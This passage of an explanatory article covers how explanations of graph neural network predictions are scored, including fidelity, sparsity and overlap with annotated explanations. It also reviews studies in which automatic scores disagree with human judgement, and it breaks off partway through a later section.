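# Why explanation metrics for graph neural networks can disagree with human judgement, and the case for datasets with annotated explanations

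## What is an explanation of a graph model's prediction, and how is it scored?

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges. The nodes and edges can be atoms and bonds, people and friendships, or papers and citations. A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that makes predictions from a graph by repeatedly passing information between connected nodes. People use GNNs for tasks such as predicting the properties of molecules and monitoring financial transactions.

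A trained GNN returns a label and a probability, but no reason for them. An explainer is a method that takes the trained model and a single prediction, and marks the nodes, edges or features behind that prediction. Different explainers can mark different parts of the same graph, so researchers rank them with automatic scores. The rankings depend on what those scores measure, and Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, still find no consensus on what makes a graph explanation good.

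### One molecule, one prediction

The molecule 4-nitroaniline, for example, is a ring of six carbon atoms with an amino group (NH₂) at one end and a nitro group (NO₂) at the other. If atoms are nodes, bonds are edges and the hydrogens are left out, its graph has ten nodes and ten edges. Six edges form the ring, one joins the ring to the amino nitrogen, one joins it to the nitro nitrogen, and two join the nitro nitrogen to its oxygens. Each node carries features, such as the element, and an edge can carry the type of bond.

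Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave a common form to the computation that many such models perform. Every node $v$ starts with a vector of numbers $h_v^0$ built from its features. In round $t$ it receives messages from its neighbours $N(v)$, adds them up and updates its own vector:

$$h_v^{t+1}=U_t\Big(h_v^t,\ \sum_{u\in N(v)} M_t(h_v^t,h_u^t,e_{uv})\Big)$$

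Here $e_{uv}$ denotes the features of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The function $M_t$ forms each message and $U_t$ updates each node's vector. Training fits both functions. After one round, the nitro nitrogen's vector depends on its two oxygens and the carbon next to it. After two rounds, that carbon's vector also depends on the oxygens. Information from the oxygens takes six rounds to reach the amino nitrogen at the far end, but many GNNs run only two or three.

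The last step can still combine information from the two ends of the molecule. In graph classification, where the whole graph gets one label, a readout function $R$ combines all the final node vectors into a single prediction, $\hat{y}=R(\{h_v^T \mid v\in G\})$, which must be the same whatever order the atoms come in. One example is MUTAG, a dataset in which each molecule is labelled by whether it causes mutations in a bacterium.

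Node classification has no readout, because each node gets its own label. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a GNN predicting that a person in a social network will take up basketball, since many of that person's friends enjoy ball games. With $k$ rounds of message passing, only nodes within $k$ steps of a node can affect its prediction, so an explainer has to search only that neighbourhood, which the paper calls the computation graph.

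### How explainers choose what to mark

The simplest methods use gradients and were adapted from image models. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) applies one of them, sensitivity analysis, to graphs. Sensitivity analysis measures an input's importance by the squared norm of the output's gradient with respect to that input, so an input is important if a small change in it would change the output a lot. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network, which leaves only the inputs that increase the output.

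For each prediction, GNNExplainer learns a new mask that gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, and a second mask over the node features. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to maximise the mutual information between the masked graph and the model's prediction. In practice, this keeps the probability the model assigns to its original prediction as high as possible, while a penalty keeps the mask small. The edges with values above a threshold then form a subgraph.

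*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces PGExplainer, which trains one small neural network, shared by all the graphs, on nearly the same objective. This network takes the GNN's vectors for the two ends of an edge and returns the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation, so it can mark a new molecule without further training. In the paper's illustration, it marks the NO₂ group of a mutagenic molecule.

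SubgraphX, described in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), looks for an explanation among connected pieces of the graph below a size limit. It starts from the full graph and prunes nodes step by step, using Monte Carlo tree search to decide which prunings to try. It gives each piece a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that is roughly the average change in the prediction when the piece joins various sets of the nodes around it.

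The choice between scoring edges and scoring pieces matters because an edge's importance can depend on other edges. PGExplainer treats the selection of each edge as independent of the others, and a mask with one number per edge is easily read the same way. But Ying and colleagues point out that an edge is sometimes important only because another path closes a cycle with it. In 4-nitroaniline, for example, cutting any one of the carbon ring's six bonds breaks the ring, so there is no sensible answer to which bond matters most, though an explainer that scores edges will still give one.

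### Scores that need only the model

Fidelity is the most direct test. Remove the marked part, or keep nothing else, and see how far the prediction changes. The definitions here follow Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey that shares its lead author with the SubgraphX paper. Let $G_i$ be one of $N$ graphs, $m_i$ the marked part, $G_i^{1-m_i}$ the graph without the marked part and $G_i^{m_i}$ the marked part alone. Write $f(G)_{y}$ for the probability that the model gives to class $y$. The probability versions are then

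$$\text{Fidelity+}^{prob}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(G_i)_{y_i}-f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\right)$$

$$\text{Fidelity-}^{prob}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(G_i)_{y_i}-f(G_i^{m_i})_{y_i}\right)$$

The accuracy versions look only at the predicted class. Let $c(G)$ be the class that the model predicts for a graph $G$, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise:

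$$\text{Fidelity+}^{acc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{1}[c(G_i)=y_i]-\mathbb{1}[c(G_i^{1-m_i})=y_i]\right)$$

$$\text{Fidelity-}^{acc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{1}[c(G_i)=y_i]-\mathbb{1}[c(G_i^{m_i})=y_i]\right)$$

A good explanation has a high Fidelity+, because removing the important part of the graph should worsen the prediction, and a low Fidelity-, because that part should be enough by itself. The probability versions of these metrics are more sensitive than the accuracy versions. With two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.90 to 0.55 changes the probability score by 0.35 but doesn't change the accuracy score.

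Papers define these scores differently, and the differences can change a ranking. In the survey, $y_i$ is the class that the model itself predicted, so the first indicator always equals 1 and $\text{Fidelity+}^{acc}$ is the share of graphs whose predicted class changes. *GInX-Eval* (2023) instead gives formulas with the true label and with absolute differences, which hide the information carried by the sign. In the survey's own benchmark, SubgraphX has a Fidelity- of about -0.11 on a set of tweets turned into graphs, so on average the marked words alone gave the predicted class a higher probability than the whole tweet did. The signed formula scores this as better than a perfect match, whereas absolute differences count every such rise as an error. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) compares the full set of class probabilities before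 and after everything outside the marked part loses its original values. Its score, called graph explanation faithfulness, is $1-e^{-KL}$, where $KL$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Despite the name, higher values mean a less faithful explanation.

Fidelity alone would reward an explainer for marking everything. The whole graph reproduces the prediction perfectly, has a Fidelity- of exactly zero, and explains nothing. Hence the second score, sparsity, which is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out:

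$$\text{Sparsity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{|m_i|}{|M_i|}\right)$$

with $|m_i|$ the number of marked elements and $|M_i|$ the number in the whole graph. Higher is better, provided that fidelity holds up. Since a larger marked part tends to raise Fidelity+, Yuan and colleagues advise comparing explainers at equal sparsity in their survey. Even that is not quite fair, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in another survey called *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, object: dropping half the edges may do nothing to a node with a large neighbourhood and wreck the prediction for a node with a small one.

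"Sparsity" has a second meaning. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for graph explainers, defines it as the entropy of the importance scores, because entropy works for masks with fractional values. Lower entropy is better. Equal weight on three edges out of ten gives $\log 3\approx 1.10$, and equal weight on all ten gives $\log 10\approx 2.30$.

A fidelity score also needs a baseline. In the survey's benchmark, at a sparsity of 0.7, random explanations reached a Fidelity+ of 0.12 on BBBP, a set of molecules, and 0.49 on BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset. A score of 0.5 would beat the best explainer on BBBP, which got 0.45, but would barely beat random explanations on BA-2Motifs.

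### Scores that need an annotation

Some datasets come with an annotated explanation, the part of each graph that the dataset's makers record as the reason for its label. The literature often calls it the ground truth. Explanation accuracy is the overlap between this annotation and what the explainer marked. With $E$ for the set of marked edges and $A$ for the annotated ones,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|E\cap A|}{|E|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|E\cap A|}{|A|},\qquad \text{Jaccard}=\frac{|E\cap A|}{|E\cup A|}$$

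Higher is better for all three, and the same formulas work for nodes or features. An explainer can get perfect recall by marking the whole graph, or perfect precision by marking a single correct edge. The Jaccard overlap penalises both strategies because its denominator includes every false mark and every miss.

Papers also define "accuracy" in different ways. Li and colleagues define it as $|E\cap A|/|E|$, which is precision. Others define it as the share of all edges on which the marking and the annotation agree, including edges that both leave out. This second measure can give poor explanations high scores when they are small and the graph is large, and Rathee and colleagues report that earlier work proposed precision as a remedy. For example, suppose an explainer marks three edges, the annotation has four, and only one edge is in both. In a graph of 10 edges they agree on 5, for a score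 of 0.5. In a graph of 100 edges they agree on 95, so the score rises to 0.95 although the explanation is no better.

A label can also have more than one valid explanation. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of MUTAG, where a carbon ring with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group is a valid explanation for labelling a molecule mutagenic. They therefore compute the Jaccard overlap between the generated explanation and each valid annotation, and report the highest.

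### What the marked part should match

The overlap formulas work with any reference set, and what the score means depends on which set is used. An explanation can match the model's evidence, which is the part of the input that this trained model relies on. It can match the label rule, which is the rule or mechanism that determines the correct label in the dataset, whether or not any model has learned it. It can also match what a person expects to see marked, which varies from person to person.

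For 4-nitroaniline, the label rule, a chemist's explanation and the features the model uses can easily differ. Suppose a dataset's makers label a molecule mutagenic when its ring carries a nitro or an amino group. A chemist who knows only the standard warning signs might point to the nitro group. The model may instead rely on ring bonds, because the harmless molecules in its training data happened to have fewer rings. Ring bonds would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data without being part of the label rule. An explainer that marks the ring would be right about the model but wrong about the label, and the chemist will think the explainer is broken.

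Two terms from research on language processing apply here. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the model's prediction is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation may mistake that explanation for the model's reasoning.

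Most work on graph explanations prioritizes faithfulness. In their survey, Yuan and colleagues ask for features that are important "for the model, not our humans". Nerini and colleagues argue that a trained model may have learned patterns that differ from human-defined labels, and that explanations should then reflect the model. Fidelity is the usual attempt to measure faithfulness.

Explanation accuracy is harder to classify as faithfulness or plausibility. Li and colleagues treat it as plausibility. Rathee and colleagues do too when the reference is a set of words that human readers gave as their reasons, and they object to calling such a match "accurate" because it does not show that the model reasons the same way. This seems right for references that come from people. But when a dataset's makers plant a small subgraph that determines the label, the reference is the label rule, whether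 or not anyone finds it convincing. Overlap with that rule is evidence of faithfulness only if there is a separate reason to believe that the model relies on the planted subgraph. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it may not, either because it has learned only one of several rationales that lead to the same label or because it is a weak predictor that uses something else entirely.

An experiment can sometimes identify at least part of the evidence a model uses. Rathee and colleagues take nodes with incorrect labels, connect each one to training nodes with the same label, and retrain the GNN. If the model now predicts a node's incorrect label and did not before, the added edges very probably caused the change. They then compute the explanation's precision and recall against those edges. The formulas are the same as above, but these scores bear on faithfulness because the reference comes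 from an experiment on the model.

This is hard to reconcile with the strictest position in the debate. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that an evaluation of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanations nor human-provided gold labels. They argue that people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they say, no one can obtain supervision for the problem. They also imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with its help, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Their argument rules out human approval as a test of faithfulness. Their claim about supervision looks too strong, because retraining with added edges does provide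 some supervision, though only for changes that the experimenter made.

Excluding human judgement does not make fidelity a direct measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes every measure of faithfulness as a proxy with its own assumptions, and notes that conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

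A person may also reject an explanation when the model uses no shortcut. Baldassarre and Azizpour built a toy network of people in which a sick person infects each neighbour through any contact that is not virtual, unless the neighbour is immune. They trained a GNN to predict who would be ill after one step and asked why a certain healthy person became infected. Sensitivity analysis gave high importance to that person, because someone sicker at the start would have been more infected at the end. This correctly describes how the output varies, but few people would call it the cause of the infection. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that splits the output into contributions from the inputs, gave high importance to the sick neighbour and the contact between the two. The model and the infection rule were the same in both cases, but the methods define importance differently, and people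 usually have causes in mind.

### The same explanation, scored both ways

Suppose a GNN predicts that 4-nitroaniline, the ten-bond molecule from earlier, is mutagenic with probability 0.90 (the probabilities here are invented). The explainer marks three bonds, which are the one from the ring to the nitro nitrogen and the two ring bonds beside it. Removing these bonds lowers the probability to 0.30, and keeping only them gives 0.85. The dataset's annotation has four bonds, which are the three in the nitro group (counting the one that attaches it to the ring) and the one that attaches the amino group. Only the bond from the ring to the nitro nitrogen is in both sets.

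| Score | Calculation | Value | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+, probability | 0.90 − 0.30 | 0.60 | higher |
| Fidelity-, probability | 0.90 − 0.85 | 0.05 | lower |
| Fidelity+, accuracy | 1 − 0 | 1 | higher |
| Fidelity-, accuracy | 1 − 1 | 0 | lower |
| Sparsity | 1 − 3/10 | 0.7 | higher |
| Precision | 1/3 | 0.33 | higher |
| Recall | 1/4 | 0.25 | higher |
| Jaccard overlap | 1/(3 + 4 − 1) | 1/6, or 0.17 | higher |

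This explanation scores well on fidelity and sparsity because three of the ten bonds nearly reproduce the prediction on their own, and the prediction collapses without them. It scores poorly on overlap. Three bonds drawn at random would share 1.2 with the annotation on average, so the explainer did slightly worse than chance. Accepting the nitro group alone as a second valid annotation, as Agarwal and colleagues do, raises the Jaccard overlap only to 1/5. A chemist would see a corner of a ring attached to the nitrogen of a nitro group, without its two oxygens, which corresponds to nothing in chemistry.

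Both verdicts can be correct, and the numbers in the table are consistent with two different cases. The model may rely on that corner of the ring, in which case the explainer has found the model's evidence and the annotation describes something the model never learned. Or the model may rely on the nitro group when it gets a whole molecule, and the values 0.30 and 0.85 may reflect only how it reacts to fragments unlike anything in its training data.

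## What evidence shows that scores and people disagree?

To test the disagreement directly, researchers can score a set of explanations automatically, ask people to rate the same explanations, and check whether the scores and ratings correlate. Researchers have done this for tabular data and question answering, and found mostly weak correlations. On graphs, some studies compare scores with chemical annotations and involve no people, while others ask people which explanations they prefer without scoring those explanations. There is therefore little direct evidence on graphs, and the general claim that graph metrics disagree with human judgement is partly an inference from other kinds of data.

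### Molecules with annotated explanations

Agarwal and colleagues ran eight explainers, with random marking as a baseline, on three chemically annotated sets of molecules from their software library, GraphXAI. In Benzene (12,000 molecules), the GNN has to tell whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, and the annotation is the ring's six atoms. In Fluoride-Carbonyl (8,671 molecules), a positive molecule contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen), and the annotation combines the two. Mutag (1,768 molecules) is a trimmed version of the mutagenicity data, with annotations such as NH₂ and NO₂ groups.

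Each explainer marked the top 25% of a graph, and each marking received two scores. Accuracy is the best Jaccard overlap with any valid annotation, and higher is better. Unfaithfulness is the $1-e^{-KL}$ score described earlier, and lower is better. If the model gives its class a probability of 1 on the whole molecule and $q$ on the masked copy, the divergence is $-\ln q$ and unfaithfulness is $1-q$, the drop in probability.

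| Explainer | Benzene: accuracy | Benzene: unfaithfulness | Mutag: accuracy | Mutag: unfaithfulness | Fluoride-Carbonyl: accuracy | Fluoride-Carbonyl: unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.108 | 0.513 | 0.044 | 0.590 | 0.087 | 0.440 |
| Gradient | 0.122 | 0.262 | 0.022 | 0.598 | 0.132 | 0.210 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.291 | 0.551 | 0.085 | 0.672 | 0.005 | 0.500 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.205 | 0.438 | 0.036 | 0.649 | 0.089 | 0.315 |
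| Integrated Gradients | 0.044 | 0.182 | 0.049 | 0.443 | 0.091 | 0.174 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.129 | 0.444 | 0.031 | 0.618 | 0.094 | 0.423 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.154 | 0.433 | 0.042 | 0.503 | 0.078 | 0.426 |
| PGExplainer | 0.169 | 0.375 | 0.046 | 0.504 | 0.079 | 0.372 |
| SubgraphX | 0.371 | 0.513 | 0.039 | 0.611 | 0.008 | 0.466 |

On Benzene, the two scores lead to nearly opposite conclusions. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, has the best (lowest) unfaithfulness score, 0.182. But its accuracy of 0.044 is the worst of all the methods and less than half that of random marking (0.108). SubgraphX has the best accuracy, 0.371, but its unfaithfulness of 0.513 is the same as random marking's. If the model was certain of its original prediction, the atoms marked by Integrated Gradients would preserve a probability of about 0.82 on average,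 while those marked by SubgraphX would preserve about 0.49, roughly chance level for two classes.

A quarter of an average molecule in the Benzene dataset is about five atoms. If three of the five lie in a six-atom ring, the overlap is 3/8, which is roughly SubgraphX's average. If only one does, the overlap is 1/10, and Integrated Gradients averages less than 1/20. Someone looking at the atoms Integrated Gradients marks would have trouble finding the ring.

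Mutag is harder to interpret because hardly any explainer beats chance. Six of the eight have an accuracy within 0.013 of random marking's 0.044. Only Grad-CAM, which weights the model's final node vectors by their gradients, clearly beats random marking, with an accuracy of 0.085. It also has the worst unfaithfulness score, 0.672. Integrated Gradients again has the best (lowest) unfaithfulness score, 0.443, with an accuracy of 0.049.

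On Fluoride-Carbonyl the scores largely agree. Plain gradients score best on accuracy and second best on unfaithfulness, while SubgraphX and Grad-CAM score worst on both and do worse than random marking. SubgraphX, the most accurate explainer on Benzene, has an accuracy of 0.008 here.

The rank correlation between the two scores is 1 if they order the explainers identically and −1 if the orders are opposite. Calculated from the averages in the table, without the random baseline, it is −0.81 on Benzene, 0.14 on Mutag and 0.81 on Fluoride-Carbonyl. Eight explainers are too few for firm conclusions, but getting both −0.81 and 0.81 would be unlikely if the two scores generally conflicted or generally agreed.

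Whether explainers mark nodes or edges can also affect whether the two scores agree. Agarwal and colleagues also built a synthetic graph with small house-shaped motifs. When the explainers marked nodes, SubgraphX had the best accuracy (0.324) and the best unfaithfulness (0.254). When they marked edges in the same graph, PGExplainer had the best unfaithfulness (0.171) but was less accurate than random marking (0.117 against 0.135). SubgraphX was the most accurate (0.271), but its unfaithfulness was worse than random marking's (0.548 against 0.419).

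No people judged the explanations in these experiments. The chemical annotations only stand in for human judgement, and they do so better in some datasets than in others. A chemist asked to show that a molecule contains a benzene ring would almost certainly circle the ring, so the Benzene annotation is a good substitute. On Mutag, where the question is whether a molecule causes mutations, two chemists could reasonably mark different groups. The benchmark by Rathee and colleagues comes a little closer to human judgement because its reference for some texts is the words that human readers gave as their reasons, but those readers never saw the explanations either.

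### Explanations that looked wrong or unreadable to researchers

Yuan and colleagues judged four explanations by eye in their survey. Two are of molecules from BBBP, a dataset that records whether compounds can cross the blood-brain barrier, and the model had correctly predicted that both can. The explanations mark a chain of carbon and nitrogen atoms in one molecule and a ring of them in the other. Yuan and colleagues say that the chemical meaning of these patterns is unclear and that users without chemical knowledge would struggle with them. The other two explanations come from Graph-SST2, which turns sentences into graphs with a word or symbol at each node. In a negative sentence, the marked words are "has nothing fresh", which anyone can understand.

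The fidelity scores in the same survey do not show this difference. At a sparsity of 0.7, SubgraphX, the survey's best explainer, had a Fidelity+ of 0.45 on BBBP and 0.32 on Graph-SST2, and its Fidelity- was close to zero on both (−0.02 and −0.03). By these measures, it did about as well on the molecules as on the sentences.

This is weak evidence, though. It consists of four pictures, with no study participants, and the explainer that produced them isn't named in the survey's text. The judges had also built the sentiment graphs themselves and went on to recommend them for evaluating explainers. More importantly, being unable to read an explanation is different from disagreeing with it. A non-chemist looking at a marked ring of carbon and nitrogen has no opinion about whether it is the right ring. Even a chemist may not have one, because much in chemistry and biology is still unexplained,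 as Yuan and colleagues point out.

*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer case of an explanation that scored well and looked wrong. Its method explains a whole class of nodes at once. It picks representative nodes, then has a large language model write a rule that separates nodes like these from the rest, first as code and then in plain English. Fidelity in this paper is the share of test nodes on which the rule's answer matches the GNN's prediction, and measuring it doesn't require removing edges or nodes.

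One of their datasets contains 48,921 users of the question-and-answer site Yandex Q, with an edge wherever one user has answered another's question. The GNN predicts which users will stay active. Active users tend to connect to other active users, and inactive users also connect mostly to active ones. But the rule for inactive users required at least half of a user's immediate neighbours to be inactive, the opposite of the pattern in the data. The method's fidelity on this dataset was still 0.92.

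To find out why, Armgaan and colleagues drew the neighbourhoods of inactive users twice, once with the true labels and once with the GNN's predictions. The GNN had predicted that the neighbours were inactive too. The rule therefore correctly described a mistaken model, which fits the model's low precision of 0.68 on inactive users.

The wording of the rules probably added to the confusion. The language model built its rules from summaries that count the neighbours' *predicted* labels, so an "inactive" neighbour in a rule is one that the GNN predicted to be inactive. A reader who knew the site well and took "inactive" to mean actually inactive would reject a rule that described the model accurately.

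### User studies that computed no scores for what people saw

Armgaan and colleagues also surveyed 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering and at least basic knowledge of machine learning. Each participant answered five questions. For each question, they saw the same explanation as a short text and as a drawing of one or more subgraphs, and said which they preferred. All the explanations were of whole classes rather than single predictions. The researchers left node features out of the text to keep the content equal, since a drawing cannot show a vector of 128 numbers.

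Participants chose the text over the subgraph in 200 of 300 comparisons. (An appendix gives the total as 275 in one place, but the five questions add up to 300.) Most participants chose text on every question, though one split was only 36 to 24, which could be chance (p = 0.08). The researchers had picked a small, simple subgraph for that question to check that people weren't choosing text out of habit. Of the 60 participants, 45 chose text more often and 15 chose subgraphs more often.

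The researchers in this study designed both forms to carry the same content, so a score that depends only on content would rate them equally, yet people preferred one of them two to one. People respond partly to presentation, which fidelity does not measure. This evidence of disagreement is indirect, because nobody in the study compared two explainers, or an explanation with high fidelity against one with low fidelity.

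Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, found something similar with 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners, three quarters of them academics. They used a network of 400 basketball players with Twitter connections as edges, where a GNN predicts whether a player earns more than the median. They also used a network of 1,000 films, with an edge between films that share an actor, where a GNN predicts each film's rating. For each task, participants saw three kinds of explanation in random order:

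- GNNExplainer's output, which is a subgraph and a list of feature importances
- a story that the language model GPT-4o wrote from that output
- the output and the story together

After each one they rated their agreement with eight statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

GNNExplainer's output alone averaged between 2.8 and 3.9 on the eight statements. The story scored significantly higher on four of them: understandability (4.3 against 3.3), satisfaction (3.8 against 3.0), convincingness (3.8 against 3.2) and suitability for communicating the prediction to others (3.8 against 2.8). It also averaged higher on trust, insight, confidence and future use, but not significantly. Output and story together scored higher than the output alone on all eight, and 19 of the 20 participants said the stories were a useful addition.

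Cedro and Martens did not compare these ratings with any automatic score either, and they leave quantitative metrics to future work. Their comparison is also harder to interpret than the one between text and drawings, because the stories add content. For the film *8½*, the GNN predicted a rating of 7.96. GPT-4o's story describes the film's low box-office revenue as a significant influence that may indicate limited commercial reach despite high artistic value, and the long running time as a possible sign of an experimental style. A subgraph and a list of importances contain no such reasons, and nobody tested whether these reasons had anything to do with the GNN's prediction.

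Participants found stories like this more convincing than the bare output. Ratings are therefore an awkward standard for explanations, because they may rise partly for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Scores and ratings of the same explanations

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this directly, but on tabular data. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would change the model's prediction. For example, the explanation might be that the model would have called a mushroom edible if its odour had not been fishy.

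The study used three public datasets, on edible and poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. The researchers trained a classifier on each and generated counterfactual explanations with a single method, which succeeded for 991 of 2,108 test cases. From the successful cases, they sampled 85 explanations (30 for mushrooms, 30 for obesity and 25 for heart disease) to cover a wide range of metric values.

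The researchers recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 167. Each participant rated 12 explanations, and each explanation had about 24 raters. Participants judged whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, on a four-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". Answers to the five questions were highly consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.88), so the researchers also averaged them into one rating. They then computed seven metrics for the same explanations.

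| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | number of features that changed |
| Proximity | total size of the changes |
| Closeness | average distance from the changed input to its five nearest training examples |
| Diversity | how independent the changed features are of one another |
| Oracle score | product of the probabilities that two separately trained models give to the new class |
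| Trust score | distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the predicted class |
| Completeness | share of the importance of the top five features that belongs to the changed ones |

"Sparsity" is a count here, so lower is better, unlike the share that graph papers report under the same name.

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). This correlation accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

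The results for the separate datasets are quite different from the pooled result. For mushrooms, sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness had negative correlations with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and diversity, trust score and completeness reached 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlations were significant. Diversity changed sign between datasets, much as the relation between accuracy and unfaithfulness did on molecules. A pooled correlation near zero can hide this. Some of the significant results may be due to chance, because seven metrics, six ratings and three datasets make 126 correlations, and about six of those would pass the 5% threshold even with no real effect.

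Liedeker and colleagues conclude from the mushroom results that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. This assumes that higher ratings are better, but the questionnaire coded "definitely yes" as 1 and "definitely no" as 4, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. If it wasn't reversed, the results would mean that people preferred more and larger changes. Reversing the scale changes the direction of the correlations but not their strength.

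Papers often report several metrics in the hope that together they capture quality. Liedeker and colleagues tested this by trying to predict people's ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven metrics, using five types of model. They evaluated the predictions on held-out explanations with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average rating. Mean $R^2$ was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the case they show in detail, random forests peaked at 0.33 with three metrics and got worse when more were added.

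The small samples limit what these failures can show. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more. For the heart disease dataset, even an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.4. A linear model with seven predictors and fewer than 30 data points will usually predict badly on new data, even if the predictors carry some information.

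Participants also agreed little with one another, and their average ratings were only modestly reliable. If average ratings have reliability $\rho$, even a metric that tracked true quality perfectly would correlate with them at only $\sqrt{\rho}$, or about 0.71 when $\rho = 0.5$. The explanations also received similar ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.22 for the combined rating on a four-point scale, which leaves little variation for a metric to predict.

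In response to the concern about sample size, Liedeker and colleagues argue that a metric good enough to replace human judgement would show a large effect, which their study could detect. They add that correlations below 0.3 have little practical use. This is a fair argument against using any of these metrics in place of people. It is weaker evidence that the scores measure something different from what people judge, because small samples and noisy ratings would also produce weak correlations.

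The study is also limited as evidence about graphs because none of its seven metrics measures fidelity, meaning how the prediction changes when part of the input is removed or only part is kept. The nearest equivalent is whether the counterfactual flips the prediction. All 85 counterfactuals did, so the study could not test whether people prefer explanations that do better on this. Its results apply to fidelity only by analogy.

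An earlier study, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022), tested a score closer to explanation accuracy. It used HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset in which a system receives a question and parts of ten Wikipedia articles, then returns an answer and, as its explanation, the sentences that support it. A public leaderboard ranks systems by a combined score for how much their answers and supporting sentences overlap with human annotations.

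Schuff and colleagues used crowdworkers to study the explanations of ten systems from the leaderboard. They also built five artificial systems to cover extreme cases, such as one that pairs correct answers with random sentences. The automatic scores correlated poorly with human ratings of quality. The scores also became less informative as researchers used them more, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it.

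One of their examples suggests how this can happen. The question is about the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. The annotation has two sentences, the first placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and the second giving the Kalahari's area. A system returned the right answer with the first sentence and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi, so its precision and recall were both 0.5. It would have scored the same with the second sentence in place of the first, but a reader who wants to check the answer would find that version much more useful.

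This result casts doubt on the idea that annotated explanations will make scores agree with human judgement. HotpotQA already has human annotations, and overlap with them still predicted people's ratings poorly. An annotated graph dataset could have the same problem if it is meant to predict which explanations people will like, though not necessarily if it is meant to record the rule that determines the labels.

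Liedeker and colleagues cite two more results in support of their own. In M4, a benchmark for methods that score input features, common faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with one another and sometimes gave contradictory rankings of the methods. In work on reconstructed images, standard similarity measures agreed poorly with human judgements of recognisability. As they describe these results, neither directly tests whether explanation metrics agree with human judgement, because M4 compares metrics with one another and the image work does not concern explanations.

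Who does the judging also matters. Schuff and colleagues argue that explanation quality can only be assessed within a group of similar users, because goals and background knowledge change what counts as a good explanation. Liedeker and colleagues recruited from the general public. Cedro and Martens recruited people who knew machine learning, as did Armgaan and colleagues. None of the three studies set out to recruit chemists, whose opinion would matter most for explanations involving molecules.

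The explanations people rate highly may also not be the ones that help them most. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people trusted one of two decision-support systems more and rated it as more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other. A graph metric's correlation with ratings may therefore not show whether it picks out the explanations that help people make better decisions.

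## Why do scores and people disagree?

A score and a person can disagree because of the model, the score or the person. If the model relies on something unexpected, a faithful explanation will look wrong. If the score depends on something other than the model's evidence, a poor explanation can get a high score. The person may also be unable to judge what the explainer marked. These causes can occur together, which makes it hard to tell whether the score or the person is right in a given case.

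### Models that learned something unexpected

The familiar cause is a shortcut, like the ring bonds in the earlier example. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious cause. A model only has to recognise one of two classes to separate them, and can give the other as its default answer.

They tested twelve explainers on eight GNN architectures, using four synthetic datasets for graph classification and two for node classification. They computed a fidelity score and the overlap with the annotated explanation. They call this overlap "plausibility", although no people rated the explanations. Plausibility here is the probability that a random node in the annotated part gets a higher importance than a random node outside it, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

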